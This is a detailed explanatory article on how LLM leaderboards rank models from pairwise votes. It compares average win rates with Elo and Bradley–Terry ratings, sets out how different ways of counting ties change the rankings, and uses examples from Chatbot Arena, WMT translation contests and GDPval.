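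The score was pooled and counted ties as wins. More judgments shouldn't lower such a score, since they add wins and losses in the same proportions. Bojar and colleagues couldn't explain the pattern but suggested that some systems might have collected more judgments because they were bad. Judges could skip a screen before starting on it, and they may have preferred screens with an obviously bad translation, which are easier to rank.

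The correlation may also have been due to chance. With 17 systems, one this strong would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But Bojar and colleagues checked eight language pairs, and the probability of finding at least one such correlation among them is about 15%. The correlation for German into English was slightly positive, at 0.146, and the one for English into Spanish depended largely on two very weak systems.

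They also checked whether systems scored lower because they were compared with the human reference translation too often. In English–German, the systems compared with it more often had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.433, but across all language pairs the correlation was only −0.107. The direct effect must have been small. The reference appeared in roughly 19% to 26% of a system's screens, and on those screens only one of the system's four comparisons was with the reference. The extra losses would have lowered an average system's score by about one point, while the scores were spread over tens of points.

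If judges did skip difficult screens, the organizers chose the systems uniformly but ended up with unevenly distributed judgments. The same can happen on an arena, where visitors can leave without voting. Ties have a similar effect because they leave a pair with fewer decisive votes. The average win rate corrects for the uneven counts in all these cases, but not for any difference between the people who vote on close matches and those who skip them.

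### Does the average ignore opponents' strength?

Singh and colleagues reject averaging win rates as "naive". They argue that it ignores how strong the opponents are, requires every model to play every other, and treats all wins equally. But they describe the method as "simply counting how often they win", which fits the pooled win rate better than the average. Their objection is correct for the pooled win rate, as Y's 77.7% shows, and so is Sakaguchi and colleagues' similar complaint about WMT's scores.

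The objection fails when the table is complete and the weights are equal, because all the models then have nearly the same opponents. For example, the averages for X and S both include results against Y and W, and the only other result in each is from the match between X and S.

The only difference is that no model plays itself, so the best model never faces the strongest opponent. We can remove this difference by adding an imaginary match for each model against itself, with a win rate of 50%. Every model then has exactly the same four opponents:

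| Model | Average win rate | With a match against itself |
|---|---|---|
| X | 65.0% | 61.25% |
| S | 64.3% | 60.75% |
| Y | 58.3% | 56.25% |
| W | 12.3% | 21.75% |

The order always stays the same, because the extra match adds 50 points to every model's total and every total is then divided by the same number. An average over a complete table therefore doesn't give any model an advantage for facing weaker opponents.

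One more point of win rate against a weak model raises the average as much as one more point against a strong model, but every model has the same opportunity to earn those points. How much a weak opponent should count depends on what the leaderboard is for.

Singh and colleagues are right that the method needs every pair of models to be compared. If some pairs are missing, the averages again depend on the strength of each model's opponents, and equal weights don't prevent this. This is why X fell to third without its match against W.

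### What weighting can't repair

#### Pairs without votes

Reweighting votes cannot make up for pairs of models that were never compared. LMArena has such pairs because it retires some models before others arrive. By May 2025, it had collected over three million votes on more than 400 models, enough to give each of the roughly 80,000 pairs nearly 40 votes if an even spread had been possible. If 205 of 243 models are inactive, a new model can be compared with at most the other 38, so a direct average "against all other models" would cover 16% of the 243.

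Arena's own method is also limited, because the confidence intervals that Chiang and colleagues proposed assume that every pair keeps some minimum chance of being picked. When the site retires a model, that chance drops to zero for every pair that includes it. Bradley–Terry ratings can still connect the retired model to newer ones through shared opponents if those connections are good enough. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models with known strengths. The ratings put the models in the right order when all of them could meet, but misplaced four of the seven when each could meet only some of the others.

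#### Votes from different months

Even a pair with thousands of votes can have a misleading win rate if the votes are old. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Suppose model X beats model Y on 70% of English prompts and 40% of others. X's win rate is 62.5% when a quarter of prompts are in other languages and 55% when half are, although neither model has changed.

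The four-model table has 55% for this pair. If the pair's votes had come from the earlier period, X's average would be 67.5% instead of 65.0%, and its lead over S would be more than four times as large. The pair would still have the same weight as every other pair in X's average, so equal weighting would not correct the error.

Retiring a model makes such errors permanent. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on another. The first kind dominated the early battles and the second kind dominated the later ones. When the researchers removed D halfway through, B rose in the Bradley–Terry ranking and D fell. An average win rate would have the same problem. On an even mix of tasks, B would beat D 55% of the time, but if D left while nearly all the prompts were of the first kind, B's recorded win rate against D would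 be about 90%. Because B has only three opponents, this would add almost 12 percentage points to its average.

#### Votes on different prompts

In an arena, different pairs also answer different prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a page about one of the datasets that Arena has released, notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs, though Arena removes many repeats before it publishes its data. The difference in prompts is a problem if some pairs get a different mix, but it is harmless if the site assigns pairs to prompts at random, because each pair then gets a similar mix.

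The win rate between two models can change with the share of their votes that came after the first vote in a conversation. On the version of the site launched in May 2025, a visitor can ask a follow-up question after voting, and two new models answer it with the earlier winning answer as part of the conversation. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes were the first in their conversation. In later votes, Google's Gemini models won less often and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate fell much less from the first vote to the second when the previous winner was also a Gemini model.

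Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting these votes in the rankings. According to Arena, the prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder and to involve more coding. Voters also favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added terms to its Bradley–Terry calculation to correct for both biases. A simple average of the raw votes doesn't correct for them, and pairs of models that met mostly before March have few or none of these votes.

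#### Votes from different people

Voters may also differ from one pair to another. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They weighted votes inversely by pair, as Chiang and colleagues had done, and still found that preferences varied with task, time and, most of all, language. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

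Individual placings like this one need caution, because Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, which is far too few to rank 52 models. However, voters who shared a language agreed with each other more than random groups did, which suggests the differences between languages are real. If one pair of models gets its votes mostly from English speakers and another mostly from Russian speakers, weighting by pair doesn't change either mix of voters.

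A leaderboard could also weight the votes within each pair so that every pair had the same mix of languages. HUMAINE similarly adjusts its scores to match census figures. But each pair would need enough votes in each language. Moondra and colleagues' data covers 116 languages, and its 52 models form 1,326 pairs with an average of 67 votes each.

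## What leaving out ties does

The caption on Chatbot Arena's chart also lists "no ties" as an assumption, so the average win rate leaves them out. Excluding ties can move a model's average by several points and sometimes changes which of two models ranks higher.

### Four ways to count a tie

For one pair of models, let *w* be the share of votes that a model wins, *l* the share it loses, and *t* the tie rate, so that the three add up to 1. In the earlier invented example, 45 of 100 people preferred model A, 30 preferred B, and 25 picked neither. If all 25 count as ties, the four usual conventions give these scores:

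| A tie counts as | Formula | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a full win for both | w + t | 70% | 55% | 125% |
| a win for neither | w | 45% | 30% | 75% |
| half a win for both | w + t/2 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 100% |
| nothing (dropped) | w / (w + l) | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Until 2011, WMT's official score counted ties as wins, and the organizers also published a version that counted only outright wins. Arena's ratings and HUMAINE's Winshare count a tie as half a win.

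The models' average win rates have a mean of 50% only if ties are dropped or counted as half a win for each model. If ties count as wins for neither model, the mean falls below 50% by half the average tie rate. A mean of 42% therefore implies an average tie rate of 16% across pairs.

A leads B under all four conventions. In a single pair, the model with more wins always leads, because both models have the same number of ties. The lead is w − l, or 15 points, under the first three conventions, but 20 points when ties are dropped.

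### How dropping ties stretches a lead

Under half credit, a model's distance from 50% is

w + t/2 − 1/2 = (w − l)/2

With ties dropped, it is

w/(w + l) − 1/2 = (w − l) / (2(w + l))

Since w + l = 1 − t, the second distance is the first one multiplied by

1 / (1 − t)

In the example, A's win rate is 7.5 points above 50% when ties get half credit. The tie rate is 25%, so dropping ties multiplies this distance by 1/0.75, putting A's win rate 10 points above 50%. If half the votes were ties, dropping them would double the distance.

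If every pair has the same tie rate, leaving out ties multiplies every average's distance from 50% by the same factor, so the order stays the same. For example, if 20% of the votes in every pair of the four-model table were ties, counting each tie as half a win would give X 62.0% instead of 65.0% and W 19.9% instead of 12.3%.

The order can change when tie rates differ between pairs. In another invented example, models A and B each have 100 votes against each of the same two rivals:

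| | Against the first rival | Against the second rival |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 30 wins, 10 losses, 60 ties | 40 wins, 60 losses |
| **B** | 55 wins, 45 losses | 50 wins, 50 losses |

B has no ties, so it averages 52.5% under every convention. A's average depends on what happens to its 60 ties:

| A tie counts as | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| a full win for both | 65.0% | 52.5% |
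| nothing (dropped) | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| half a win for both | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| a win for neither | 35.0% | 52.5% |

Leaving out ties gives A a record of 30 to 10, or 75%, against the first rival, which more than offsets its 40% against the second. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the 75% to 60%.

Someone who switched from the first rival to A would get a better answer 30 times in 100, a worse one 10 times, and no clear difference the other 60 times, for a net gain of 20. Against the second rival, A has a net loss of 20, which cancels that gain. Half credit measures this balance, because its distance from 50% is always half of the net gain, w − l. Dropping ties instead measures how often the model wins when a voter sees a difference.

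When two models are close, counting a few ties as half-wins can reverse their order. X leads S in the four-model table because it won 90 of its 100 decisive votes against W, while S won 88. If the X–W pair also had six ties and no other pair had any, half credit would lower X's rate against W to 87.7% and put S in first place.

### A reversal in a translation contest

Bojar and colleagues found a real case in WMT's 2010 contest for translation from English into Czech. A system called CU-BOJAR scored higher than its rival PC-TRANS when ties counted as wins, and lower when they did not. The published scores are enough to work out the other two conventions, and a third system, ONLINEB, is included for comparison:

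| System | Tie rate | Ties as full wins | Ties as wins for neither | Half credit | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONLINEB | 21.3% | 70.4% | 49.1% | 59.8% | 62.4% |
| CU-BOJAR | 20.6% | 65.6% | 45.0% | 55.3% | 56.7% |
| PC-TRANS | 12.7% | 62.1% | 49.4% | 55.8% | 56.6% |

(Bojar and colleagues report CU-BOJAR's tie rate as 20.4%, but their scores give 20.6%.) These pooled rates also include comparisons with the human reference translation.

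CU-BOJAR is 3.5 points ahead of PC-TRANS when ties count as wins and 4.4 points behind when only outright wins count. This swing equals the difference between their tie rates. When a tie counts as half a win, PC-TRANS is slightly ahead. With ties dropped, the two are so close that rounding in the published scores could decide which one leads. PC-TRANS also has more outright wins than ONLINEB, although ONLINEB is clearly ahead of it under every other convention.

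Each system had about 1,500 comparisons, so Bojar and colleagues doubted that chance explained the swing. They suggested that PC-TRANS tied less often because its translations were more distinctive. Its makers had tuned this commercial product by hand over a long period, using very different resources from the other entrants. PC-TRANS was the sole winner in 71 of the 385 sets of five translations that included it, compared with 53 of 401 for CU-BOJAR.

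Bojar and colleagues concluded that counting ties as wins favors systems that often tie, and that counting only outright wins favors systems that rarely do. They recommended dropping ties, and WMT did so in 2012.

Hopkins and May (2013), in *Models of Translation Competitions*, illustrated the problem with two equally good systems, A and B. Each wins a third of their comparisons and they tie the remaining third, so both score 2/3 if ties count as wins. Then someone enters a copy of B under another name. B always ties with its copy, so its score rises to 5/6 while A's stays at 2/3. If only outright wins count, the copy instead lowers B's score from 1/3 to 1/6.

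Dropping ties leaves A and B at 50% with or without the copy, and so does giving half credit. The example therefore counts against the two extreme conventions but doesn't help to choose between dropping ties and giving half credit.

### Objections to dropping ties

Sakaguchi and colleagues objected that if judges nearly always find two systems equivalent, the final ranking should take this into account. Suppose two nearly identical models tie 98 times in 100 and one wins the other two votes. Dropping ties gives the winner a 100% win rate against the other model, while counting each tie as half a win gives it 51%. The average then gives that 100% as much weight as the result from any other pair.

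They also cited Hopkins and May for the principle that having to throw out data to avoid biasing a model suggests a problem with the model. Hopkins and May wrote this about WMT's decision to exclude human reference translations, but the principle also applies to ties, which their own model keeps. In that model, a judge perceives each translation's quality with some random error and calls a tie if the two perceived qualities are closer than a fixed distance.

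Hopkins and May proposed choosing between scoring methods by how well they predict held-out comparisons, including ties. The average win rate can't be tested this way as it stands because it assigns no probability to ties, so Sakaguchi and colleagues had to leave it out of one of their comparisons of methods.

These objections are strongest for pairs with very high tie rates. If all the tie rates are moderate and similar, dropping ties changes the size of the gaps between models but rarely changes how the models rank.

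### Models that predict ties

Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to predict ties as well as wins. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested the two best-known extensions on Chatbot Arena's votes.

The first, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, adds a threshold *h*. A voter picks a winner only if one answer seems better by more than *h*. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

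P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a + h))

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b + h))

and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With *h* = 0 there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

Davidson's model, from 1970, gives each of the three outcomes a weight:

- A wins: e^a
- B wins: e^b
- tie: v × e^((a + b)/2)

The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The number *v* controls how common ties are. In both models, ties are most likely when the two strengths are equal.

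#### What is left after dropping the ties

Under Davidson's model, the chance that A wins a decisive vote is

e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, with the same strengths. The weight for ties has disappeared, so *v* has no effect on how the decisive votes split. For example, let *v* = 1 and let A's weight be nine times B's. A then wins 69.2% of all votes, loses 7.7% and ties 23.1%. With ties dropped, A wins 90% of the remaining votes, which matches the 9 to 1 odds implied by the strengths.

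Under Rao and Kupper's model, the decisive votes don't follow Bradley–Terry. Take three models, A, B and C, with equal gaps in strength, so that e^(a − b) and e^(b − c) are both 3, and let e^h = 2. A wins 60% of its votes against B and loses 14.3%, so its odds in decisive votes are 4.2 to 1. B has the same odds against C. Under Bradley–Terry, A's odds against C would be the product of these, 17.6 to 1, but Rao and Kupper's formulas give 15.5 to 1.

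No set of Bradley–Terry strengths can match all three results, but the error is small in percentage terms. A wins 94.0% of its decisive votes against C, and Bradley–Terry predicts 94.6%.

If voters followed Davidson's model, dropping ties would not bias an estimate of the models' relative strengths. It would still discard some information, because a high tie rate is a sign that two models are close.

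In both statistical models, the tie rate depends only on the gap in strength. If either were exactly right, giving ties half credit and dropping them would rank the compared models in the same order on a complete table, since the stronger of two models would do better against any given opponent under both conventions. A reversal like the one between A and B in the earlier example can happen only if tie rates depend on something other than strength.

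#### How well the models fit

Ameli and colleagues' data run to September 2024. They contain 1,374,996 comparisons of 129 models, and 20.4% of the comparisons are ties. Voters had compared 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs of models, about 42%.

Neither of the older statistical models predicted ties well. Rao and Kupper's was off by an average of about 104 ties per pair and Davidson's by about 110, where the average gives more weight to large errors and to pairs with many votes. Ameli and colleagues then let the threshold vary from pair to pair. To avoid fitting thousands of unrelated thresholds, they made each one the sum of contributions from the two models being compared.

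The most detailed version of this approach cut the error of Rao and Kupper's model from 104 ties to 17. But it has 2,709 adjustable numbers, compared with 130 in the original, and only 3,455 pairs to fit them to. When Ameli and colleagues held back a tenth of the votes for testing, the original model's error on them was 67 ties and the most detailed version's was 66. A version with about half as many adjustable numbers had an error of 32.

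Halving the error on new votes is a real improvement, but it is much smaller than the reduction of "two orders of magnitude" claimed in the paper's summary. That figure appears to refer to predictions of each model's overall tie rate, which is easier to predict than the tie rate for each pair of models.

Tie rates on Chatbot Arena therefore depend on which two models meet, as well as on the gap in strength between them, so reversals are possible, but they don't seem to be common. Ameli and colleagues ranked the 129 models in 30 ways, including Bradley–Terry with half credit and Bradley–Terry without ties. Even the two rankings that differed most agreed on the order of about 98% of model pairs. The top of the list was stable, and most of the disagreement was lower down.

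### How common ties are

In the slides for a conference talk with the same title, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) put ties at "over a third" of Chatbot Arena's data, much higher than 20.4%. The lower figure probably leaves out "both are bad" votes, which the slides include. The paper's dataset has about 280,000 ties. Adding 267,000 "both are bad" votes would bring the combined share to one third, and these votes would then make up 16% of the total, which is plausible.

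Other data from the site support the higher figure for the two kinds of vote together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each of three Arena datasets were draws. Dropping ties makes every lead 1.5 times as large as it is under half credit if one third of votes are ties, and 1.26 times as large if 20.4% are.

The tie rate also depends on which answers people can choose from. WMT's judges in 2010 gave each translation one of five ranks, and 16.8% of the resulting comparisons were ties. Bojar and colleagues pointed out that a judge who clicked at random would produce 20% ties. On Chatbot Arena, two of the four buttons are for votes with no winner, so random clicking would produce no winner in half of all votes.

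HUMAINE shows how much the tie rate depends on the question, because the same people answered several questions about the same conversations. Petrova and colleagues report tie rates of 10% for the overall winner and 65% for trust, ethics and safety. If a model scored 55% on both questions with half credit for ties, dropping ties would raise its score to 55.6% for the overall winner and to 64.3% for trust, where the larger increase would come entirely from the higher tie rate.

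Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the 65%. The models may be about equally safe, or ordinary conversations may seldom involve trust and safety. The second seems likely to explain much of the 65%, since participants chose their own topics and most just wanted information.

Older participants called more ties. For the overall winner, the tie rate rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. This difference hardly affects win rates. If a model has a 60% win rate when ties count as half a win, leaving ties out would raise it to 61.1% in the younger group and 61.4% in the older one. On how well the models did the task, the tie rate rose from 32% to 39%, and the same 60% would become 64.7% in the younger group and 66.4% in the older one.

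### What voters mean by a tie

Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the two models are equally good. Tang and colleagues suspected that ties depend more on the prompt. If someone asks for the capital of France, nearly any model will answer correctly, so a tie is little evidence of how the two would compare on a harder request.

They tested this idea with four rating systems that update after every vote: Elo, TrueSkill, a version of Bradley–Terry, and Glicko-2. The votes came from about 106,000 contests between text models, 24,000 between models that search the web, and 30,000 between models that interpret images. For each vote in order, they used the current ratings to predict a win, a loss or a draw, and then updated the ratings. In a second run, they skipped the update after draws but still predicted them.

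Skipping the rating updates for draws improved predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of rating system and dataset. The average gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain came from ignoring draws.

These gains are relative and quite small. On the web search data, for example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. The gains are evidence that half credit for ties adds more noise than information to ratings of this kind. This gives some support to dropping ties, but Tang and colleagues didn't test average win rates.

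In a study of which prompts lead to draws, GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Voters were more likely to pick a winner on the most subjective prompts, perhaps because people react more strongly to creative writing. Ratings in between made no significant difference.

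The rating gap between the two models mattered much less. Draws were about equally common at almost every gap, and only slightly less common in the most uneven tenth of matches, where the ratio was between 0.89 and 0.96. Tang and colleagues took this as further evidence that draws don't indicate equal ability.

However, Davidson's model also predicts a weak link over this range. If a third of votes are ties when two models are equal, it predicts 30% ties when one of them wins three-quarters of the decisive votes. The ratio of the two tie rates is 0.91, much like the one that Tang and colleagues found. The link with easy and objective prompts is better evidence for their view, because neither Davidson's model nor Rao and Kupper's includes the prompt as a variable.

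If ties depend mostly on the prompts, and every pair of models gets a similar mix of prompts, their tie rates will be similar and dropping ties will rarely change the ranking. The ranking is more likely to change when the mix differs between pairs. A pair that gets many simple factual questions will have more ties, and its win rate without them will be based on the minority of prompts where the answers differed noticeably.

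### When both answers are bad

An ordinary tie shows only that the voter preferred neither answer, while a "both are bad" vote also shows that neither answer was good enough for the voter. Chatbot Arena's average win rate and its ratings treat the two kinds of vote the same way.

Suppose model A wins 80 of 100 votes against B and loses 20. Model C wins 8 votes against D and loses 2, and voters reject both answers in the other 90. With ties left out, A and C both have a pair win rate of 80%, even though C's users were nearly always dissatisfied. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 80% and C 53%, but 45 of C's 53 points still come from answers that voters called bad.

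An alternative is to give half credit for ordinary ties and nothing for "both are bad." In the earlier example with 45 votes for A, 30 for B, 15 ties and 10 "both are bad" votes, A would score 52.5% and B 37.5%. The scores add to 90%, and the missing 10% is the share of prompts on which both models failed. Averages calculated this way could all rise together as models improved, which is impossible for the average win rate.

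Such a score would also depend more on the prompts. If visitors started asking harder questions, every model's score could fall even if no model had changed. The two kinds of vote probably come from different prompts, since two models are more likely to both succeed on an easy question and to both fail on a hard one. Tang and colleagues have only one category of draw, so their results can't show whether this is true.

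### "Wins" and "wins or ties"

How a company counts ties can change how its results sound. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares AI models with human professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report or preparing a set of slides. Experts in each occupation judge whether the AI's work is better than, as good as, or worse than a professional's, without knowing which is which. Each model is compared only with human professionals, so its win rate is not an average over several opponents.

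In the first results, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, counting both wins and ties. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports this correctly, but TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* describes the same number as how often the AI did better than an expert.

The mistake matters because it could change which side appears to be ahead. If 47.6% is Claude's share of wins and ties combined, the professionals won the other 52.4% outright and were ahead under all four conventions. If it were Claude's share of wins alone, and another 10% of comparisons were ties, the professionals would have won only 42.4% and Claude would have been ahead.

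For the same reason, an AI that wins as often as it loses scores above 50% when ties count as wins. With 20% ties, it would score 60%.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed these rates of "wins or ties":

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

GPT-5.5 therefore lost to the professionals in 15.1% of comparisons. How often it beat them depends on how many of the rest were ties, and the table doesn't separate the two. Three hypothetical tie rates give very different results:

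| If the tie rate was | Outright wins | Half credit | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.9% | 79.9% | 83.2% |
| 30% | 54.9% | 69.9% | 78.4% |
| 50% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 69.8% |

If 50% of comparisons were ties, it would be accurate to report either that GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals on 85% of tasks or that it beats them on 35%. Counting only outright wins could also change the order of the AI models. Claude Opus 4.7 would have more wins than GPT-5.5 if GPT-5.5's tie rate were more than 4.6 points higher than Claude's. Tie rates differed by more than that in the Czech contest, where CU-BOJAR's and PC-TRANS's were 7.9 points apart.

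OpenAI's later announcements don't give newer percentages. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported Elo scores on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the benchmark, of 1,747.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,759.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If these scores follow the usual Elo scale, the 12-point gap gives Fable 5 an expected 51.7% of the points in a direct match. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, don't include GDPval.

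## How the average compares with Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Average win rates often put models in nearly the same order as Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings. If every pair of models has equal weight and both calculations treat ties the same way, Bradley–Terry ratings always give the same order as average win rates, even if voters don't behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The two orders can differ when some pairs have many more votes than others. A gap in ratings also means something different from a gap in average win rates.

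### Elo ratings and the order of the votes

The original Elo system updates both competitors' ratings after every contest:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the win probability given the current gap in ratings, and K controls how far one contest can move a rating. Chatbot Arena's code started every model at 1000 points and set K to 4. If A has 1100 points and B has 1000, A's expected result is 0.64. A gains 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 points if it wins and loses 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 if it loses. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

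Final Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and each wins 50 of their 100 votes. If A's wins all come first, A finishes about 66 points behind B. If B's wins all come first, A finishes about 66 points ahead. A's win rate against B is 50% in both cases.

Recent votes also count for more than old ones. With K at 4, a vote's effect on a model's rating halves after about 120 more votes against evenly matched opponents. If a model had 12,000 votes, the latest 500 would carry about 94% of the weight.

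This suits chess, because players improve and decline, and it lets them update their ratings without a central record of every game. Chatbot Arena had a complete record, and most of its models never changed. Chiang and colleagues tried to find a value of K that kept the ratings steady but still let strong newcomers rise quickly. They ended up shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and calculating Elo ratings for each one. Combining the results gave stable ratings, but the confidence intervals from the same shuffles were too wide.

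In December 2023, with over 130,000 votes, Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry ratings, which don't depend on the order of the votes. The new ratings were very similar to the Elo ratings, and the rankings were almost the same. The new confidence intervals reflected the real uncertainty better and were wider for recent models with few votes.

Bradley–Terry ratings assume that a model stays the same, but companies can change a model without changing its name. Chiang and colleagues therefore began to rate versions of the same model separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that the March version would win 57% of the time against the June version. Voters may have preferred the March version, but the gap could also reflect different visitors and opponents, because the site had retired that version in June. The site brought it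 back to check, and it still did well after about 1,000 new votes.

The average win rate also assumes that models don't change, because it gives old and new votes on a pair the same weight.

### Fitting Bradley–Terry ratings

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the Bradley–Terry model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry developed it independently in 1952.

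The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Write w(i,j) for the number of times model *i* beat model *j*, n(i,j) for their number of decisive votes, and q(i,j) for the win rate that the fitted strengths imply. The fit maximizes

the sum, over all pairs in both directions, of w(i,j) × ln q(i,j)

Suppose we raise model *i*'s strength slightly. Each of its wins against *j* then increases this sum at a rate of 1 − q(i,j), and each of its losses reduces it at a rate of q(i,j). For all their votes together, the rate of change is

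w(i,j) × (1 − q(i,j)) − (n(i,j) − w(i,j)) × q(i,j) = w(i,j) − n(i,j) × q(i,j)

At the maximum, these terms must add up to zero over all of the model's opponents. Therefore

the sum of w(i,j) = the sum of n(i,j) × q(i,j)

The left side is the number of votes the model won, and the right side is the number its fitted strength predicts. The fit makes these equal for every model.

The same calculation relates Elo to Bradley–Terry. For a single vote, the rate of change is the result minus the expected result, which is the quantity in Elo's update. Each Elo update is therefore a small step toward a better Bradley–Terry fit, based on one vote. This helps explain why Chiang and colleagues got almost the same ranking from shuffled Elo ratings and from Bradley–Terry.

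No formula gives the strengths directly, so computers find them in repeated rounds. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe a method that the mathematician Lester Ford published in 1957. It uses s(i) = e^(strength), so that s(i)/s(j) is the odds of *i* beating *j*:

new s(i) = wins of i / the sum, over all other models j, of n(i,j) / (s(i) + s(j))

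If every model in the four-model table starts with a value of 1, the first round gives Y 1.55, X and S 1.08 each, and W 0.29. These values are twice the pooled win rates, so Y leads. Later rounds adjust for Y having won most of its votes against a weak opponent, and Y falls to third. Ford's method is reliable but slow. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) presents a rearranged formula that reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster.

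### Why equal weights give the same order

If every pair has the same number of votes, n(i,j) is the same everywhere and cancels from the equation. The same happens if the fit gives each vote a weight of 1 divided by the number of votes on its pair. In both cases,

the sum of p(i,j) = the sum of q(i,j)

where p(i,j) is the pair win rate in the actual votes. Dividing both sides by M − 1, the number of opponents, gives the average win rate on the left and the average of the fitted win rates on the right. The ratings therefore reproduce every model's average exactly.

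They don't reproduce every pair's win rate. With equal weights, the four-model table gives ratings of 356 for X, 352 for S and 316 for Y, if we set W to 0. These ratings imply the following win rates:

| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X–S | 50% | 50.6% | +0.6 |
| X–Y | 55% | 55.8% | +0.8 |
| X–W | 90% | 88.6% | −1.4 |
| S–Y | 55% | 55.2% | +0.2 |
| S–W | 88% | 88.4% | +0.4 |
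| Y–W | 85% | 86.0% | +1.0 |

The fit underestimates X's win rate against W by 1.4 percentage points and overestimates its win rates against S and Y by 0.6 and 0.8. These errors cancel, so X's fitted average is still 65.0%. The errors for each of the other three models also cancel.

To show that the order must also be the same, we can again add an imaginary match for each model against itself, with a win rate of 50%. Every model then faces the same list of M opponents. A model with rating *r* has a fitted total of

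T(r) = the sum, over all M models j, of 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − r)/400))

where R(j) is the rating of model *j*. Every term rises as *r* rises, so a model with a higher rating always has a higher total. The total is also M − 1 times the model's average win rate, plus ½ for the imaginary match. The model with the higher rating therefore has the higher average, and models with equal ratings have equal averages.

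The proof uses the Bradley–Terry curve only to describe the fitted win rates. The actual win rates can follow any pattern, including one where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. If no set of strengths matches the votes exactly, the ratings are the set that fits them most closely.

#### Preference learning and the Borda count

The same result matters for training chatbots, because developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit Bradley–Terry scores to those comparisons, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, these scores rank answers by their Borda count, and so in the same order as the average win rate. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014.

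The Borda count began as a voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its place on every ballot. Suppose each voter on an arena had a fixed ranking of five models and always voted by it. A voter's second-ranked model would beat three of its four rivals in that voter's votes, or 75%. If every voter judged every pair equally often, a model's average win rate would be the mean of these percentages over all voters.

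Siththaranjan and colleagues worry that scores can hide differences in what people want. They imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. A minority needs this information badly. Each comparison records which answer a student prefers but not how much it matters to them, so answers that mention the grants get low scores.

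They also ran a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everybody. The rest were worth twice their number half the time and nothing otherwise, so options near 1 were the best on average. The fitted scores instead closely followed the Borda count, which puts all the options above 0.8 near the middle. The scores had the order that the proof predicts even though the Bradley–Terry model was false in this simulation.

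#### What the ratings leave out

When every pair of models is weighted equally, Bradley–Terry ratings contain the same information as the full list of average win rates. Suppose X's win rate against Y fell from 55% to 50%, Y's win rate against W fell from 85% to 80%, and X's win rate against W rose from 90% to 95%. Every average and every rating in the four-model table would stay the same, even though X would no longer have an advantage over Y.

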